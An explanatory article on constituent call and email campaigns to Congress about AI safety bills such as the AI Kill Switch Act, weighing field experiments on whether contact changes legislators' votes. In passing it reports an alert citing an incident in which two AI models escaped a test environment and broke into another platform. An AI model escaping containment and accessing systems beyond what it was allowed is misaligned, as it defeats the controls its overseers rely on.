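# Constituent Contact Campaigns to Congress on AI Safety: The Evidence on Their Effect

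## What a contact campaign is and what happens to a message in a congressional office

A constituent contact campaign is an organised effort to get many people to call, email, write to or visit their legislators about the same issue. Unions, churches, businesses and gun owners have aimed such campaigns at the US Congress for generations. In 2025 and 2026, groups worried about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence ran them too, mostly to win support for rules on AI developers or to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. Contact campaigns are a form of outside lobbying, which puts pressure on legislators through the public and also includes media work and protest. In inside lobbying, professionals meet with legislators and their staff, give briefings and draft text for bills. Many groups do both at once, which makes it harder to tell what the phone calls achieved.

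### From the alert to the call

A campaign reaches its supporters through an action alert, a message that asks them to contact a legislator and usually supplies the words. A typical one is 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*. The bill, H.R. 9917, would make developers of the most powerful AI systems keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, as Lieu's office announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The alert opens with background on recent incidents in which AI systems broke into places they should not have, then gives a script. Callers state their name, city and ZIP code, urge their representative to cosponsor the bill (to add their name to it formally), give a reason in two sentences and say thank you. The call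 takes perhaps thirty seconds. Callers who reach voicemail also leave a full street address "to ensure your call is tallied". ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, supplied the alert's content.

5 Calls is a call-routing site where users pick an issue and get background, a script and their own representatives' phone numbers, according to Wikipedia's *5 Calls*. Users made about 700,000 calls through it in one week of February 2025, enough for about 1,300 to each member of Congress.

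Other methods require less or more effort from the supporter. ControlAI's *Write to your representative* provides a form message, a finished email to copy with a blank for the official's name. The tool behind the Center for AI Safety's *Reach Your Officials About AI* lets people select the AI risks that matter to them, drafts a matching email, and sends it for them after they have had a chance to edit it. The result is between a form message and a personalised one, because the text varies between senders even if they write none of it themselves. Resistbot, a text-message service, turns a user's texts into a message to their officials. In a patch-through call, the group or a phone bank it pays calls a supporter, explains the issue and transfers them to the legislator's office. Patch-through calls cost more per contact but let the organiser choose the districts. A lobby day, when constituents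 travel to the Capitol together for meetings the group has booked, costs the most.

Most people who write to Congress do so because somebody asked them to. In a 2008 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, 84% of the internet users who had sent Congress a message said a third party such as an advocacy group had prompted them, according to eWEEK. People who contact Congress are an unrepresentative minority. The political scientist Michael Neblo surveyed 1,001 adults in autumn 2025, and 22% reported contacting their member of Congress in the past year. People overstate their civic activity in surveys, so *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (Neblo 2025) estimates the true figure at about one in seven. Graduates were more likely to have made contact, and most contact came through low-effort digital channels.

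### How many people answer an alert

The biggest research dataset cannot show what share of an email list acts on a typical alert. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman, 2022) used records from a popular advocacy software platform, which covered 7,067 email campaigns from 328 organisations to 63,795 recipients and showed whether each recipient took the requested action. Because the paper was modelling persuasion, it kept only people who had acted on between 5% and 95% of their emails, and only emails that had drawn at least six responses. This excludes people who delete every alert and alerts that almost nobody answered, so any average response rate from the sample would be far too high.

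In these data, a model based only on which organisation sent an email and how each recipient tended to behave correctly predicted whether that person would act 75.7% of the time. Adding features of the writing style raised accuracy to 78.1%. Recipients acted more often on emails with concrete wording and logical argument, and slightly less often on emails with emotional appeals. These are only correlations, because the organisations did not vary their wording at random.

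Experiments are better in that respect, and *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee 2020) collects several. The political scientist Hahrie Han worked with a healthcare reform group of 3,750 members and randomly varied the email that asked them to sign a pledge. The standard email got 3.7% of its recipients to sign. Adding a paragraph that recalled the member's past dealings with the group raised this to 8.9%, and quoting the member's own earlier survey answers raised it to 11.0%. These were existing members asked for a signature, and calling a stranger's office takes more nerve, so 3.7% is probably a high estimate of the response to call alerts.

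In a study from the same collection, Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline emailed 101,451 people about climate change and told some of them that it threatened their health or their food. The warnings moved opinion toward the environmentalists' position, but the health warning cut petition signatures by 13% and the food warning by 15%. Levine and Kline think signatures fell because people hold on to their time and money when they fear for themselves. Alerts about human extinction could also reduce participation, though climate emails are only indirect evidence of that.

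### Inside the office

Someone who calls about H.R. 9917 will probably reach one of the most junior people in the office. According to *How Congressional Offices Process Constituent Communication*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a House member has at most 18 full-time staff across Washington and the district, and a staff assistant, the most common entry-level job, usually answers the phones. Representative Norma Torres of California mentioned at a December 2025 hearing that an intern often does it (transcript in Committee on House Administration, *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, 2026).

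The staffer first wants to know whether the caller lives in the district. A ZIP code can cover more than one district, which is presumably why 5 Calls asks callers in its script to leave a street address on voicemail. The office largely has to take a phone caller's word about where they live.

What staff then record varies by office. For *Managing constituent correspondence*, the political scientist Claire Abernathy surveyed and interviewed staff in 107 House offices in 2013 and 2014, and one representative told her that "there are 435 different ways it's done". Software logs emails automatically, and 95% of offices recorded every letter and email. Only 79% did so for phone calls, which staff have to enter by hand, and 9% for Facebook messages. While 89% of offices tagged contacts by issue, only 65% noted which side the constituent took. If offices that recorded calls were no more likely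 than others to note positions, a caller's position would have reached the database in about half of offices. In the rest, a call supporting the AI Kill Switch Act might be recorded only as a contact about "artificial intelligence", just like a call complaining that Congress is overregulating the industry.

More detail is lost as messages move up the office. Junior staff usually summarize them for their seniors in a mail report, which about two-thirds of offices compile weekly. Abernathy found that 34% of offices listed every issue in the report, 49% listed only the top ones and 17% listed none. Only nine offices said they broke the messages down into for and against. Half of offices sent the report to the member, according to the Forum post, which cites a 2015 study with matching figures; 78% sent it to the chief of staff and 68% to the legislative director. A quarter included some constituents'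 own words.

These numbers are old, and some members follow their calls closely. Tom Suozzi, a New York Democrat, told CBS News in February 2025 that he gets a daily report of how many calls came in and what they were about. But the way offices process messages seems not to have changed much. According to *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (Ward, 2025), each House office still analyses the trends in its own messages by hand. Ken Ward, who runs the House's in-house technology team, described a future in which a staffer who is emailed a request to cosponsor a bill would see in the same email that 500 constituents had written in about it. At present somebody has to make that connection, which is the one that matters for a campaign seeking cosponsors.

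A message can also get attention because the office has to write a reply. If the office already has a letter on the subject, a legislative correspondent matches it to the message and a colleague quickly approves it. If the subject is new, the legislative director and chief of staff usually have to approve the text, and in one study cited in the Forum post, 42% of members approved new replies themselves. The first few messages on an unfamiliar bill may therefore force an office to decide what it thinks, or at least what it is willing to say, while later messages will not. AI campaigns in particular could plausibly get attention this way, but the office surveys did not test it.

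### How much mail there is

In a 2013 survey of House offices, 42% reported fewer than 1,000 contacts a week, 39% between 1,000 and 2,000, and 19% more than 2,000, so the median was a little above 1,000. In 2016, the office of Mike Kelly, a Pennsylvania Republican, was getting over 1,000 a week, about 85% of them by email (Rau 2016, *Responding to queries big job*). By 2024, Indigov, which sells correspondence software to Congress, was putting the average for a congressional office at more than 2,000 a week.

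*The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (Noveck, 2025) gives the newest total, more than 81 million communications a year, or about 2,900 a week for each of the 535 members if divided evenly. The figure deserves some suspicion. Beth Simone Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, cited no source for it in written testimony. There it covers requests for tours and help as well as opinions on bills, but at the hearing the 81 million were described as "calls". It is also hard to reconcile with the Congressional Management Foundation's count of 200 million messages in 2004, which Fox News reported at the time. Nobody describes congressional mail as having fallen by more than half since then, so the two totals must be counting different things. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of a couple of thousand communications a week for a House office today.

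By staff estimates, at least two-thirds of incoming messages are form emails, which staff give less weight than personalised ones. Thirty calls about H.R. 9917 would make up 1.5% of a 2,000-message week. Whether they appear in a mail report that lists the top five issues depends heavily on what else people are contacting the office about. An AI campaign launched in early February 2025, as the new Trump administration began dismantling federal agencies, would have struggled to be counted at all. The Senate's phone system was then taking 1,500 to 1,600 calls a minute instead of the usual 25 to 40, according to a Senate notice that McClatchy obtained. *Senate offices receive ‘unusually high volume’ of calls in Trump’s first weeks* (Smyth, 2025) reported that Senate voicemail boxes hold only about 1,000 messages before staff must catalogue and empty them, and that one caller in Wisconsin needed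 four attempts over five days to leave a message.

### What a campaign might change, and how anyone would know

A floor vote is the outcome people usually have in mind, and it is the only one on the list that can make law. Most bills never get one, so campaigns often aim for something earlier. A cosponsorship is public and dated, so it is easy to count, but a member risks little by signing on and isn't bound to anything. An amendment can matter more than either, but it is often harder to trace because the bargaining over its wording tends to happen in private. A campaign may also draw out a public statement or get the office to pay attention to an issue it had ignored. Attention may be the most reliable result of contact, because a legislator who reads a mail report that lists top issues without positions learns that people care about AI but not what they want done about it.

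Whichever outcome a campaign picks, its effect is the difference between what the legislator did and what the same legislator would have done without the calls. What the legislator would have done, called the counterfactual, can't be observed. Comparing the legislator before and after the calls can overstate the effect, because campaigns choose their targets. In an invented example, a group floods 20 wavering representatives with calls, and 8 of them (40%) cosponsor the bill within a month, compared with 12 of the other 415 (3%). But wavering members are the most likely to move anyway. If 7 of the 20 would have signed without the calls, the calls added only one cosponsor. A before-and-after comparison can also understate the effect, because it shows no change when calls keep a nervous supporter from giving in to industry pressure.

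Other events at the time make it hard to isolate a campaign's effect. The 5 Calls alert for the AI Kill Switch Act cites a July 2026 incident in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an open letter that month from more than 1,300 employees of AI companies. A representative who signed on to the bill in August might have done so because of the news, the letter, a word from Lieu or Moran, a lobbyist's briefing, or constituents' calls. A campaign can also get the result it wanted when that result was already likely. 5 Calls' *Protect State-Level AI Regulation*, a late-2025 alert against a ban on state AI laws, acknowledged in its background text that the measure did not look likely to proceed.

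The cleanest way to isolate the effect of contact is to choose at random which legislators get the calls. With enough legislators, the contacted and uncontacted groups will have about the same mix of undecided and committed members, read the same news and meet the same lobbyists, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the contact. Advocacy groups seldom want to do this because it means leaving some persuadable legislators alone.

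## Two field experiments on emails and calls to state legislators

Two advocacy coalitions, one in New Hampshire and one in Michigan, agreed not to contact some legislators. Daniel Bergan, who studies political communication at Michigan State University, ran a field experiment in each campaign, working with his colleague Richard Cole in Michigan. Most claims that contacting a legislator works trace back to these two experiments. By Bergan's estimates, emails raised support for the New Hampshire bill by about 20 percentage points, and phone calls raised support for the Michigan bill by about 12 points.

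### Emails about smoking in New Hampshire

The New Hampshire experiment, which Bergan published in 2009, tested emails in favour of a bill for smoke-free workplaces. Magee names Bergan's partner as the Clean Air Works for New Hampshire coalition. Bergan, in *Want tougher gun laws?*, mentions the American Cancer Society, presumably a member of the coalition. Bergan randomly assigned 120 state legislators to a treatment group or a control group, and the coalition's email software let it aim its action alerts only at the treatment group. The emails came from real constituents and concerned a pending bill, but the average legislator in the treatment group got only about three.

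Magee describes the 120 legislators in Bergan's experiment as if they were the whole legislature, but New Hampshire's House alone has 400 seats. If the coalition left its firm supporters and opponents out of the experiment, as campaigns often do, Bergan measured the effect on persuadable legislators, and the average effect across the whole legislature would be smaller.

The experiment measured how legislators voted on two pivotal roll calls. *Contacting your legislator?* (Bergan, 2023) reports that emails raised support for the smoke-free side by an estimated 20 percentage points. With about 60 legislators in each group, that would be 12 extra votes.

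The estimate is large but imprecise, because 120 legislators is a small sample. If each group had 60 legislators and about half of them would have backed the bill anyway, chance alone would produce gaps between the groups of up to 18 points in 19 experiments out of 20. Bergan's estimate of 20 points is just above that, and its 95% confidence interval would run from about 2 points to 38. Adjusting for party and past votes can narrow the interval, though probably not enough for a campaign to rely on the 20-point figure.

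The small sample is also a reason to suspect that the true effect is lower than Bergan estimated. If emails really added 8 points, he would usually have found no statistically significant effect, and would have found one only when chance pushed his estimate to more than double the true effect. Striking results from small experiments tend to shrink in larger replications.

The bill was probably the ban on smoking in restaurants and bars covered in The Dartmouth's *N.H. smoking ban fails by single vote* (2006). The House passed it 189 to 156 in March 2006, and the Senate rejected it 12 to 11 the next month. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, in *New Hampshire’s Smoke-Free Law is…*, voters then replaced three senators who had opposed the ban with three who supported it, after a related group had mailed voters about the candidates' positions. The following year the Senate passed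 a ban 17 to 7, and the three new senators accounted for half of the six added votes. If this was the bill in the experiment, it failed despite a campaign with a 20-point effect on the legislators it targeted, and the later reversal was due largely to an election.

### Calls about bullying in Michigan

The Michigan bill, Matt's Safe School Law, was named after Matt Epling, a teenager who died by suicide in 2002 after severe bullying. It required every public school district to have an anti-bullying policy, which the state had previously only recommended. In 2011 the School-Community Health Alliance of Michigan, a nonprofit campaigning for the bill with several partners, let Bergan and Cole randomly choose which legislators would hear from their constituents for the study *Call Your Legislator* (2015).

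The campaign used patch-through calls. A political consulting firm phoned people in a legislator's district, asked for a registered voter, and read a short account of Epling's death and the bill. If the voter agreed to be connected, the firm told them to give their name and urge support for the bill.

The experiment covered all 148 members of the legislature, 110 representatives and 38 senators. Bergan and Cole randomly assigned them to four groups. To keep chance from putting most of the bill's supporters in one group, they first stratified the legislators by chamber, party, seats on the education committees, the Republican share of the vote in their districts, sponsorship of the current bills and their vote on an earlier bullying bill. One group got no calls. The other three had targets of 22, 33 and 65 calls per legislator, which the firm spread evenly over two weeks. Party, ideology,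 gender and several other traits did not predict which group a legislator was in (p = 0.92), as expected with random assignment.

Bergan wrote in a post for the London School of Economics that legislators in the three groups that received calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill on the final vote than those in the control group. The number of calls differed slightly from the targets, but using the actual numbers did not change the results.

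This estimate is also imprecise. An equal four-way split would leave only 37 legislators in the control group. Depending on how popular the bill already was, chance alone could produce a gap as large as 14 to 19 points between those 37 and the other 111. Stratifying and adjusting for party and ideology reduces that noise enough to make the 12-point estimate statistically significant, but the data are still compatible with a true effect of 3 points or of 20.

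The calls were one part of a larger campaign. Some coalition members lobbied legislators directly, and the Alliance asked its members to encourage young people to email and message their representatives, though nobody recorded whether they did. The press was also covering the issue. Earlier that year the state Senate had passed a different anti-bullying bill, and critics had attacked its exemptions. Bergan and Cole think this attention may explain why senators were more likely than representatives to vote for the newer version. The lottery keeps all this from biasing the comparison, but the 12 points are the effect of adding calls to a campaign that already included direct lobbying, and calls alone might have a smaller effect.

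Bergan and Cole also tested whether the calls' effect varied with any of ten legislator traits, including party, gender, ideology, first-term status and the closeness of the last election. Only party made a statistically significant difference, and it was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will be significant by luck alone. A campaign therefore can't use their data to choose which legislators to call.

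### Whether 65 calls do more than 22

Bergan and Cole found no evidence that more calls had a larger effect. The group with 65 calls per legislator showed a slightly weaker effect than the groups with 22 and 33, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Bergan's explanation is that state legislators seldom hear from constituents about most bills, so a few calls may be enough to show them that people care.

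That could be right, but the experiment was too small to show it. The groups that received different numbers of calls had about 37 legislators each. Two groups of that size would have to differ by roughly 15 to 23 percentage points to rule out chance, and the effect of getting any calls was 12. Suppose that 22 calls raised support by 8 points and 65 calls raised it by 16. A campaign would want to know that tripling its calls doubled their effect, but in groups of 37 the difference would be about three legislators, too few to rule out chance.

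There might also have been little room for calls to increase support. If 80% of legislators would have voted for the bill without any calls, calls could add at most 20 points, and the members still voting no after 22 calls are likely to be the most determined opponents. Another 43 calls might not change their votes, even if extra calls help a great deal on a closer bill.

The experiment also tested a narrow range of call volumes. No group had a target of two or three calls, so the experiment cannot show how few are enough, and none had several hundred, the number a national campaign might send to one office. The New Hampshire experiment, where about three emails per legislator went with an even larger effect, is weak evidence that a few calls would be enough, because the two experiments differed in state, issue, year and medium. Both estimates are also so uncertain that the gap between 12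 and 20 may be due to chance.

Some other evidence is consistent with Bergan's explanation. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017) starts from the idea that a large number of messages used to impress legislators because it was hard to produce. Email made extra messages easy to send, so a large number no longer proves much. In its survey of state legislators, message volume made no difference to responses on higher-salience issues and had a negative effect on lower-salience ones. These were survey answers, not votes, and legislators may not like to admit that volume sways them.

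The question matters to any group with a limited number of callers. A group that can generate about 650 calls could direct 65 to each of 10 offices or 22 to each of 30. If both numbers produce a 12-point effect, targeting 10 offices would gain about one extra vote, and targeting 30 would gain three or four. If the effect rises in proportion to the number of calls, the two plans would gain about the same number of votes. The Michigan data don't show which plan is better.

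### What 12 points means in a chamber of 110

People who summarize the Michigan experiment sometimes confuse a rise of 12 percentage points with a rise of 12 percent. If half of legislators would have voted yes anyway, a 12-point rise brings the share to 62%, while a 12 percent rise brings it to 56%.

In a chamber of 110 members, such as the Michigan House, a bill needs 56 votes for a majority. If calls reach every member and raise support by an average of 12 percentage points, the expected gain is about 13 votes (0.12 × 110). That would change the outcome only if the bill started with 43 to 55 votes. A campaign that can reach just 20 members should expect to gain about two votes, which matter only when the count is very close.

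Because the size of the effect is uncertain, so is the number of votes the calls would add. Calls to all 110 members would add about three votes if the true effect is 3 percentage points, and 22 if it is 20 points.

The average also hides differences between members. In a hypothetical chamber of 110, 60 members are certain to vote yes, 20 are certain to vote no and 30 are undecided. A 12-point effect would add about 13 votes, all from the undecided members, so calls would have to change the votes of 44% of them. That is hard to believe of a few dozen phone calls. Either many more than 30 legislators were open to persuasion, which is possible on a bill few of them had thought about, or the true effect is below 12 points. If a campaign could identify the 30 undecided members, it could get the same 13 votes with about a quarter of the calls.

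### From state capitols to Congress

Each experiment tested one bill. Even with perfect measurements, we could learn little from two bills about how much the effect varies across bills. The smoking ban and the anti-bullying policy are also both measures that many voters already like. The Dartmouth reported that 79% of residents favoured the New Hampshire ban in a poll that a supporter of the ban had commissioned.

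The legislators were also much closer to their constituents than members of Congress are. A New Hampshire representative has about 3,000 constituents, a Michigan representative about 90,000 and a member of the US House about 760,000. New Hampshire's part-time representatives have no personal staff, so an email goes to the legislator who will vote. In Congress, it goes to a junior aide and may be included in a weekly mail report. If a US House office receives a couple of thousand communications a week, 22 calls over two weeks would be about half of 1% of the total. Scaling up the number of calls to match the size of the district would assume that a congressional office reacts to 200 calls as a state legislator reacts to 22, which nobody has tested.

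Bergan's main caveat is that bullying was a low-salience issue. The media did not cover it extensively, and the parties had no clear positions on it, although some Republicans opposed the bill as a way to promote gay rights. He expected smaller effects on better-known and more polarising issues. One reason is that legislators discount people who disagree with them. The political scientists Daniel Butler and Adam Dynes showed state and local officials a letter from a hypothetical constituent, randomly varying which side of a controversial policy it took. Officials rated the writer as less knowledgeable when they disagreed with the letter. In a later survey experiment, Bergan and two colleagues found that citing a study in the letter reduced this effect. In 2023 Bergan nonetheless recommended contacting legislators to supporters of gun control, which is among the most polarising issues in American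 politics, and cited his New Hampshire result. The advice may well be sound, but a 20-point effect on a smoking bill is weak evidence of how many votes contacting legislators would win on gun control.

AI bills vary by this standard. The AI Kill Switch Act had a Democratic and a Republican sponsor from the start, and most members of Congress had probably never taken a position on shutdown mechanisms, so it resembles the Michigan bill more than a vote on guns would. A bill on which the president or party leaders have already taken sides resembles the Michigan bill much less.

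Organised opposition could also change the result. At least one conservative Christian group opposed the Michigan bill, but Bergan and Cole do not describe any rival campaign of calls against it, and neither experiment had a group of legislators that received calls from both sides. A legislator who hears from 22 supporters and no opponents can reasonably conclude that a yes vote is safe. If 22 opponents also call, the legislator learns only that the bill is controversial, and may prefer to avoid it. On AI bills, companies and their allies can afford to organise opposing calls if they think they are losing.

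Both experiments also measured votes, whereas AI safety campaigns in Congress often ask members to cosponsor bills. Calls might win cosponsors more easily than votes, but neither experiment tested this.

### Reanalyses and later experiments

Nobody has published a repeat of either experiment on another bill. The standard analysis also assumes that calls to one legislator don't affect another, which Phadke and Desmarais (2019) question in *Considering Network Effects in the Design and Analysis of Field Experiments*, because legislators take cues from colleagues they trust. If calls raise support by 15 percentage points among the members who get them, and those members then raise support in the control group by 3 points, the measured difference is only 12 points and understates the campaign's effect. The measured difference can also overstate the effect, for instance if a legislator in the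 control group feels free to vote no because a colleague has switched to yes. Phadke and Desmarais reanalysed two published experiments on state legislatures using methods that allow for influence between legislators, and found mixed evidence of it.

The wider literature contains less relevant evidence than it appears to. Magee uses four experiments to assess whether grassroots lobbying works, but two of them tested community organising against underage drinking. In one, organisers spent two and a half years in towns in Minnesota and Wisconsin, held 1,518 one-on-one meetings, and changed how police and alcohol sellers behaved. This is good evidence for patient local organising, but it has little bearing on whether a phone call changes a legislator's vote.

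Most newer experiments have studied something other than the effect of constituents' messages on legislators. In 2019 the main British campaign against Brexit randomised the emails it sent to 119,362 supporters about writing to their members of Parliament. *Mobilising support when the stakes are high* (Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues) found that mass emails affected whether supporters wrote, but did not test whether the letters changed how members voted. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer) studied legislators in four experiments in two states and found no effect, but the contact came from professional lobbyists, not constituents.

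No published field experiment has randomly assigned constituent contact to members of Congress and measured votes, amendments or cosponsorships. In April 2013 the political scientist Sarah Binder and a colleague could not recall any study of whether the volume of contact affects legislators' votes, according to Good Authority's *Does Constituent Contact Matter?* (2013). They blamed a lack of data, since only the members know how many messages they get. They still thought contact could matter, because legislators worry about voters who do not care about an issue yet but might be angry later, and a burst of mail alerts them to such voters.

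A campaign that makes its own patch-through calls avoids this data problem because it knows how many calls it put through. Experiments on congressional offices are also feasible. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with an advocacy group that was requesting meetings with 191 congressional offices, and randomly varied whether the request described the attendees as local constituents or local donors. Senior officials were available three to four times as often when the attendees were described as donors. The experiment measured access rather than votes, but the same design would work for calls. A group supporting the AI Kill Switch Act could randomly choose half of the 435 House members and direct its calls to them. If 12% of that half cosponsored the bill, compared with 5% of the other half, the difference would probably be large enough to detect.

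## Experiments with opinion polls and lobbyists' visits

Calls and emails might change votes by telling legislators what their voters think. If so, a good opinion poll of the district should also change votes, and more reliably, because it includes people who never call. Contact might also warn legislators that some voters care about a bill and may remember the vote at the next election. A legislator can know that most of the district favours the bill and still ignore that until thirty people phone. A poll that reports only which side people take gives much less of that warning. Several experiments gave legislators polls or policy briefings without any calls from constituents, which helps to separate the two explanations.

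### A poll before a vote in New Mexico

*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (Butler and Nickerson, 2011) reports an experiment in New Mexico, where the legislature met in a special session in the summer of 2008 to consider the governor's plans for a budget surplus from natural resource revenues. Butler and Nickerson worked with a state newspaper to survey 10,690 residents about the plans. They sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts, sent the other half nothing, and then looked at the votes on the spending bill, SB 24.

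The survey results should push legislators toward yes or no depending on what their constituents wanted, so an average effect would mean little. Butler and Nickerson therefore tested whether votes followed district opinion. Among legislators who got the results, those whose constituents favoured the spending were much more likely to vote for it. Among those who didn't, the correlation between constituents' support and the vote was nearly zero, according to a passage that Magee quotes.

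The sample was small again. New Mexico has 112 legislators, so each half had at most 56. The survey reached about 150 people per House district, enough to estimate opinion to within about 8 percentage points.

The experiment's sample was too small to show whether legislators passed the poll results on to like-minded colleagues. Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, argued that they had, and that the total effect was twice as large as Butler and Nickerson had reported. Coppock (2017) withdrew this argument after other researchers tried to replicate the analysis and found a coding error that had made all legislators look equally close in ideology. In the corrected analysis, the best estimate was that receiving the results lowered a legislator's own chance of voting for the bill by 25 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 62.5 points to a rise of 17.5.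 The correction doesn't overturn the original finding, which was about the match between votes and district opinion.

The poll was also more likely to influence legislators because the bill was new and attracted little public attention, so they could still learn about constituents' views. Magee notes that a survey might have less effect when an issue is already under intense debate, or when legislators and constituents discuss it often.

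The New Mexico result is only partly encouraging for contact campaigns, because a poll counts opponents as well as supporters. Suppose 40% of a district supports a bill, and a campaign connects 22 of those supporters to the legislator by phone. If the legislator treats the calls as a sample of the district, the campaign gains a vote it would have lost had the legislator seen an accurate poll. A legislator who knows how campaigns choose their callers should discount the calls. Either way, Butler and Nickerson's finding is most encouraging for campaigns whose position is already popular in the district, and those campaigns could send the legislator a poll instead.

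### An offer of data that few legislators opened

Legislators may not want to see polls of their constituents. For *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) invited 2,346 state legislators to a website with estimates of opinion in their districts on eight issues, including abortion, immigration, the minimum wage and background checks for gun buyers. The estimates were based on a large national survey from 2016. Few respondents lived in any one district, so a statistical model estimated each district's opinion from the kinds of people who lived there.

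The first of two studies invited legislators to log in through three rounds of emails and one round of phone calls, which stressed that the project was nonpartisan and academic. Only 11% logged in (14% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans), compared with 2.3% in the second study. Yet two-thirds of the legislators who answered the first study's follow-up survey said that, given polling, they would be more likely to follow their constituents' preferences than to try to change them.

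Kalla and Porter also tested whether seeing the data affected visitors to the website. They randomly assigned each visitor to see figures for either their own district or their broad region of the country, on four of the eight issues. An academic with no visible connection to the website later asked legislators to estimate their constituents' support on all eight. The estimates were off by an average of 17.5 points on issues where the legislator had seen district figures, 15.8 where they had seen regional figures and 17.9 where they had seen none. Legislators said they would vote with a clear district majority between 81% and 83% of the time, whichever figures they had seen.

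The evidence for low take-up is strong, but the evidence that the data made no difference is weaker. In the first study, only 22% of the legislators who logged in answered the survey, fewer than 60 people. The results do not rule out that the district figures cut legislators' errors by a third. The survey also asked legislators how they would vote rather than tracking their actual votes.

These results are compatible with New Mexico's. Butler and Nickerson sent legislators one number about one bill shortly before the vote, while Kalla and Porter asked legislators to log in and read about national controversies on which most had presumably taken sides years before. A related study by the political scientist Adam Thal, discussed on the Niskanen Center's podcast, had a result similar to Kalla and Porter's. Politicians overestimated how many constituents were struggling financially, and correcting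 them did not change their opinions.

Constituent contact has a practical advantage over a website because the office has to deal with it, even if no one there wanted to know what the district thinks.

### Briefings from lobbyists

Camp and colleagues instead tested facts about the policy itself. Between 2016 and 2018 they worked with three lobbyists, who briefed randomly chosen state legislators on bills and budget items already moving through the legislature. One briefing paper, for example, explained a programme of building grants for colleges and reported that the state had funded only half of the previous year's applications.

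| Experiment | Who made contact, and how | Public support measured | Without briefing | With briefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016, Southern state | Citizen advocate, in person | Cosponsoring veterans' bills | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| May 2016, Northeastern state | A college's own lobbyist, two emails | Tweets for education funding | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| January 2017, same state | Same lobbyist, email and post | Tweets for education funding | 3.4% | 2.4% |
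| March 2018, same state | President of a college association, email | Tweets for student aid | 0% | 0% |

Only the first experiment involved visits. The visitor, a disabled veteran and former legislative intern, was not a professional lobbyist. He hosted a public-access television show on which he interviewed state legislators. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him.

None of the four experiments found a significant effect. In the first three, the 95% confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than about 3 percentage points, so these null results are more informative than ones from a tiny sample. The tweets are a weak measure, though, because almost nobody tweeted in either group and a legislator can support a budget item without announcing it online.

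Camp and colleagues argue that the information in the veterans' briefings did work when a nonpartisan legislative staffer gave it to other legislators. Those legislators cosponsored 26.7% of the bills they heard about, but by chance, more of the staffer's briefings were about two bills that were popular anyway. After adjusting for this, the estimated effect falls to 4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about −2 to 10. Zelizer had found an effect of about 5 points with the same staffer a year earlier, which makes the claim more believable. On its own, the 2016 experiment can't show that legislators trusted the staffer more than the advocate.

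### What one or two briefings can test

Lobbyists usually say that their influence comes from relationships built over years, which Camp and colleagues could not randomise. All three lobbyists already had strong relationships with legislators in both the treatment and control groups. The experiments therefore measured the effect of one more briefing, much as the Michigan experiment measured the effect of adding calls to a campaign already under way.

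The design of the veterans' experiment could understate the effect of a visit. A legislator who had a meeting heard about 4 of 16 bills, and the other 12 counted as control cases. Based on the numbers assigned, these made up 636 of the 1,084 control cases. If a visit from a disabled veteran made a legislator friendlier to veterans' bills in general, part of that effect would have raised the control figure too. The two experiments with the college lobbyist have a bigger problem of this kind. Every legislator got an email asking for a tweet and was in the treatment group for one budget item and the control group for the other. These experiments can therefore test whether a research sheet adds anything to a request, but not whether the request itself works.

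The lobbyists also kept the most powerful members out of the random assignment. Before the second experiment, the college's lobbyist insisted on contacting a handful of party leaders in any case, so Camp and colleagues excluded them. The fourth experiment excluded chamber leaders and the holders of key committee posts. If lobbying works mainly by persuading a committee chair to take up a bill, or by supplying a sentence of its text, experiments on ordinary members late in the process would miss its effect.

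Camp and colleagues tried to test repeated contact using the 180 legislators who were in both of the college lobbyist's experiments. Support was 2.4% where the lobbyist had sent no briefing, 3.2% where he had sent one in only one year, and 1.2% where he had sent one in both years. Those percentages come from two, three and one cases of support, in groups of 85 to 95, which is too few to show whether a second briefing helps. Two briefings also involve far less contact than a relationship would.

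One experiment suggests that the setting of a lobbyist's visit matters. Christian Grose and colleagues randomly divided a 120-member legislature into three groups during a campaign on education funding. According to Magee, 19.5% of the group that lobbyists approached over meals and in similar social settings publicly supported the policy, compared with 7.5% of those lobbied at the office and 7.9% of those not lobbied. With about 40 legislators in each group, that is roughly eight supporters in the first group and three in each of the others, which is thin evidence. The sources also disagree about whom the lobbyists met socially. Magee says legislators, while Camp and colleagues say the lobbyists took legislative staffers to dinner.

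### Information or electoral risk

The New Mexico experiment is the clearest evidence that legislators respond to information about constituents' opinions. Butler and Nickerson's survey contained no threat and no sign that anyone cared much about SB 24, yet legislators' votes still moved toward district opinion. The New Hampshire emails and Michigan calls also fit this explanation, because they concerned bills on which legislators had probably heard little. But they fit an explanation based on electoral pressure just as well, since a person who contacts a legislator about a bill reveals both an opinion and some willingness to act on it.

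The low take-up of Kalla and Porter's website is easier to explain if legislators worry mainly about the voters who might punish them than if they are eager to learn what voters think. A poll counts a person with a passing opinion the same as one who will vote on the issue. Kalla and Porter suggest that legislators may care more about their most influential constituents than about the average one, or may see themselves as competing in a national party contest where district opinion matters less.

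There is some direct evidence that a warning can change behaviour. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters to some of 1,169 state legislators in nine states, chosen at random, warning them that false statements could damage their reputations and chances of re-election. Magee reports that fact-checkers or the media later questioned the accuracy of 1.3% of the legislators who were sent letters, compared with 2.8% of the others. If the study's three groups were equal in size, that is about 5 of 390 against 22 of 780. But avoiding a false claim is easier for a politician than changing a vote, which can mean defying the party or a donor.

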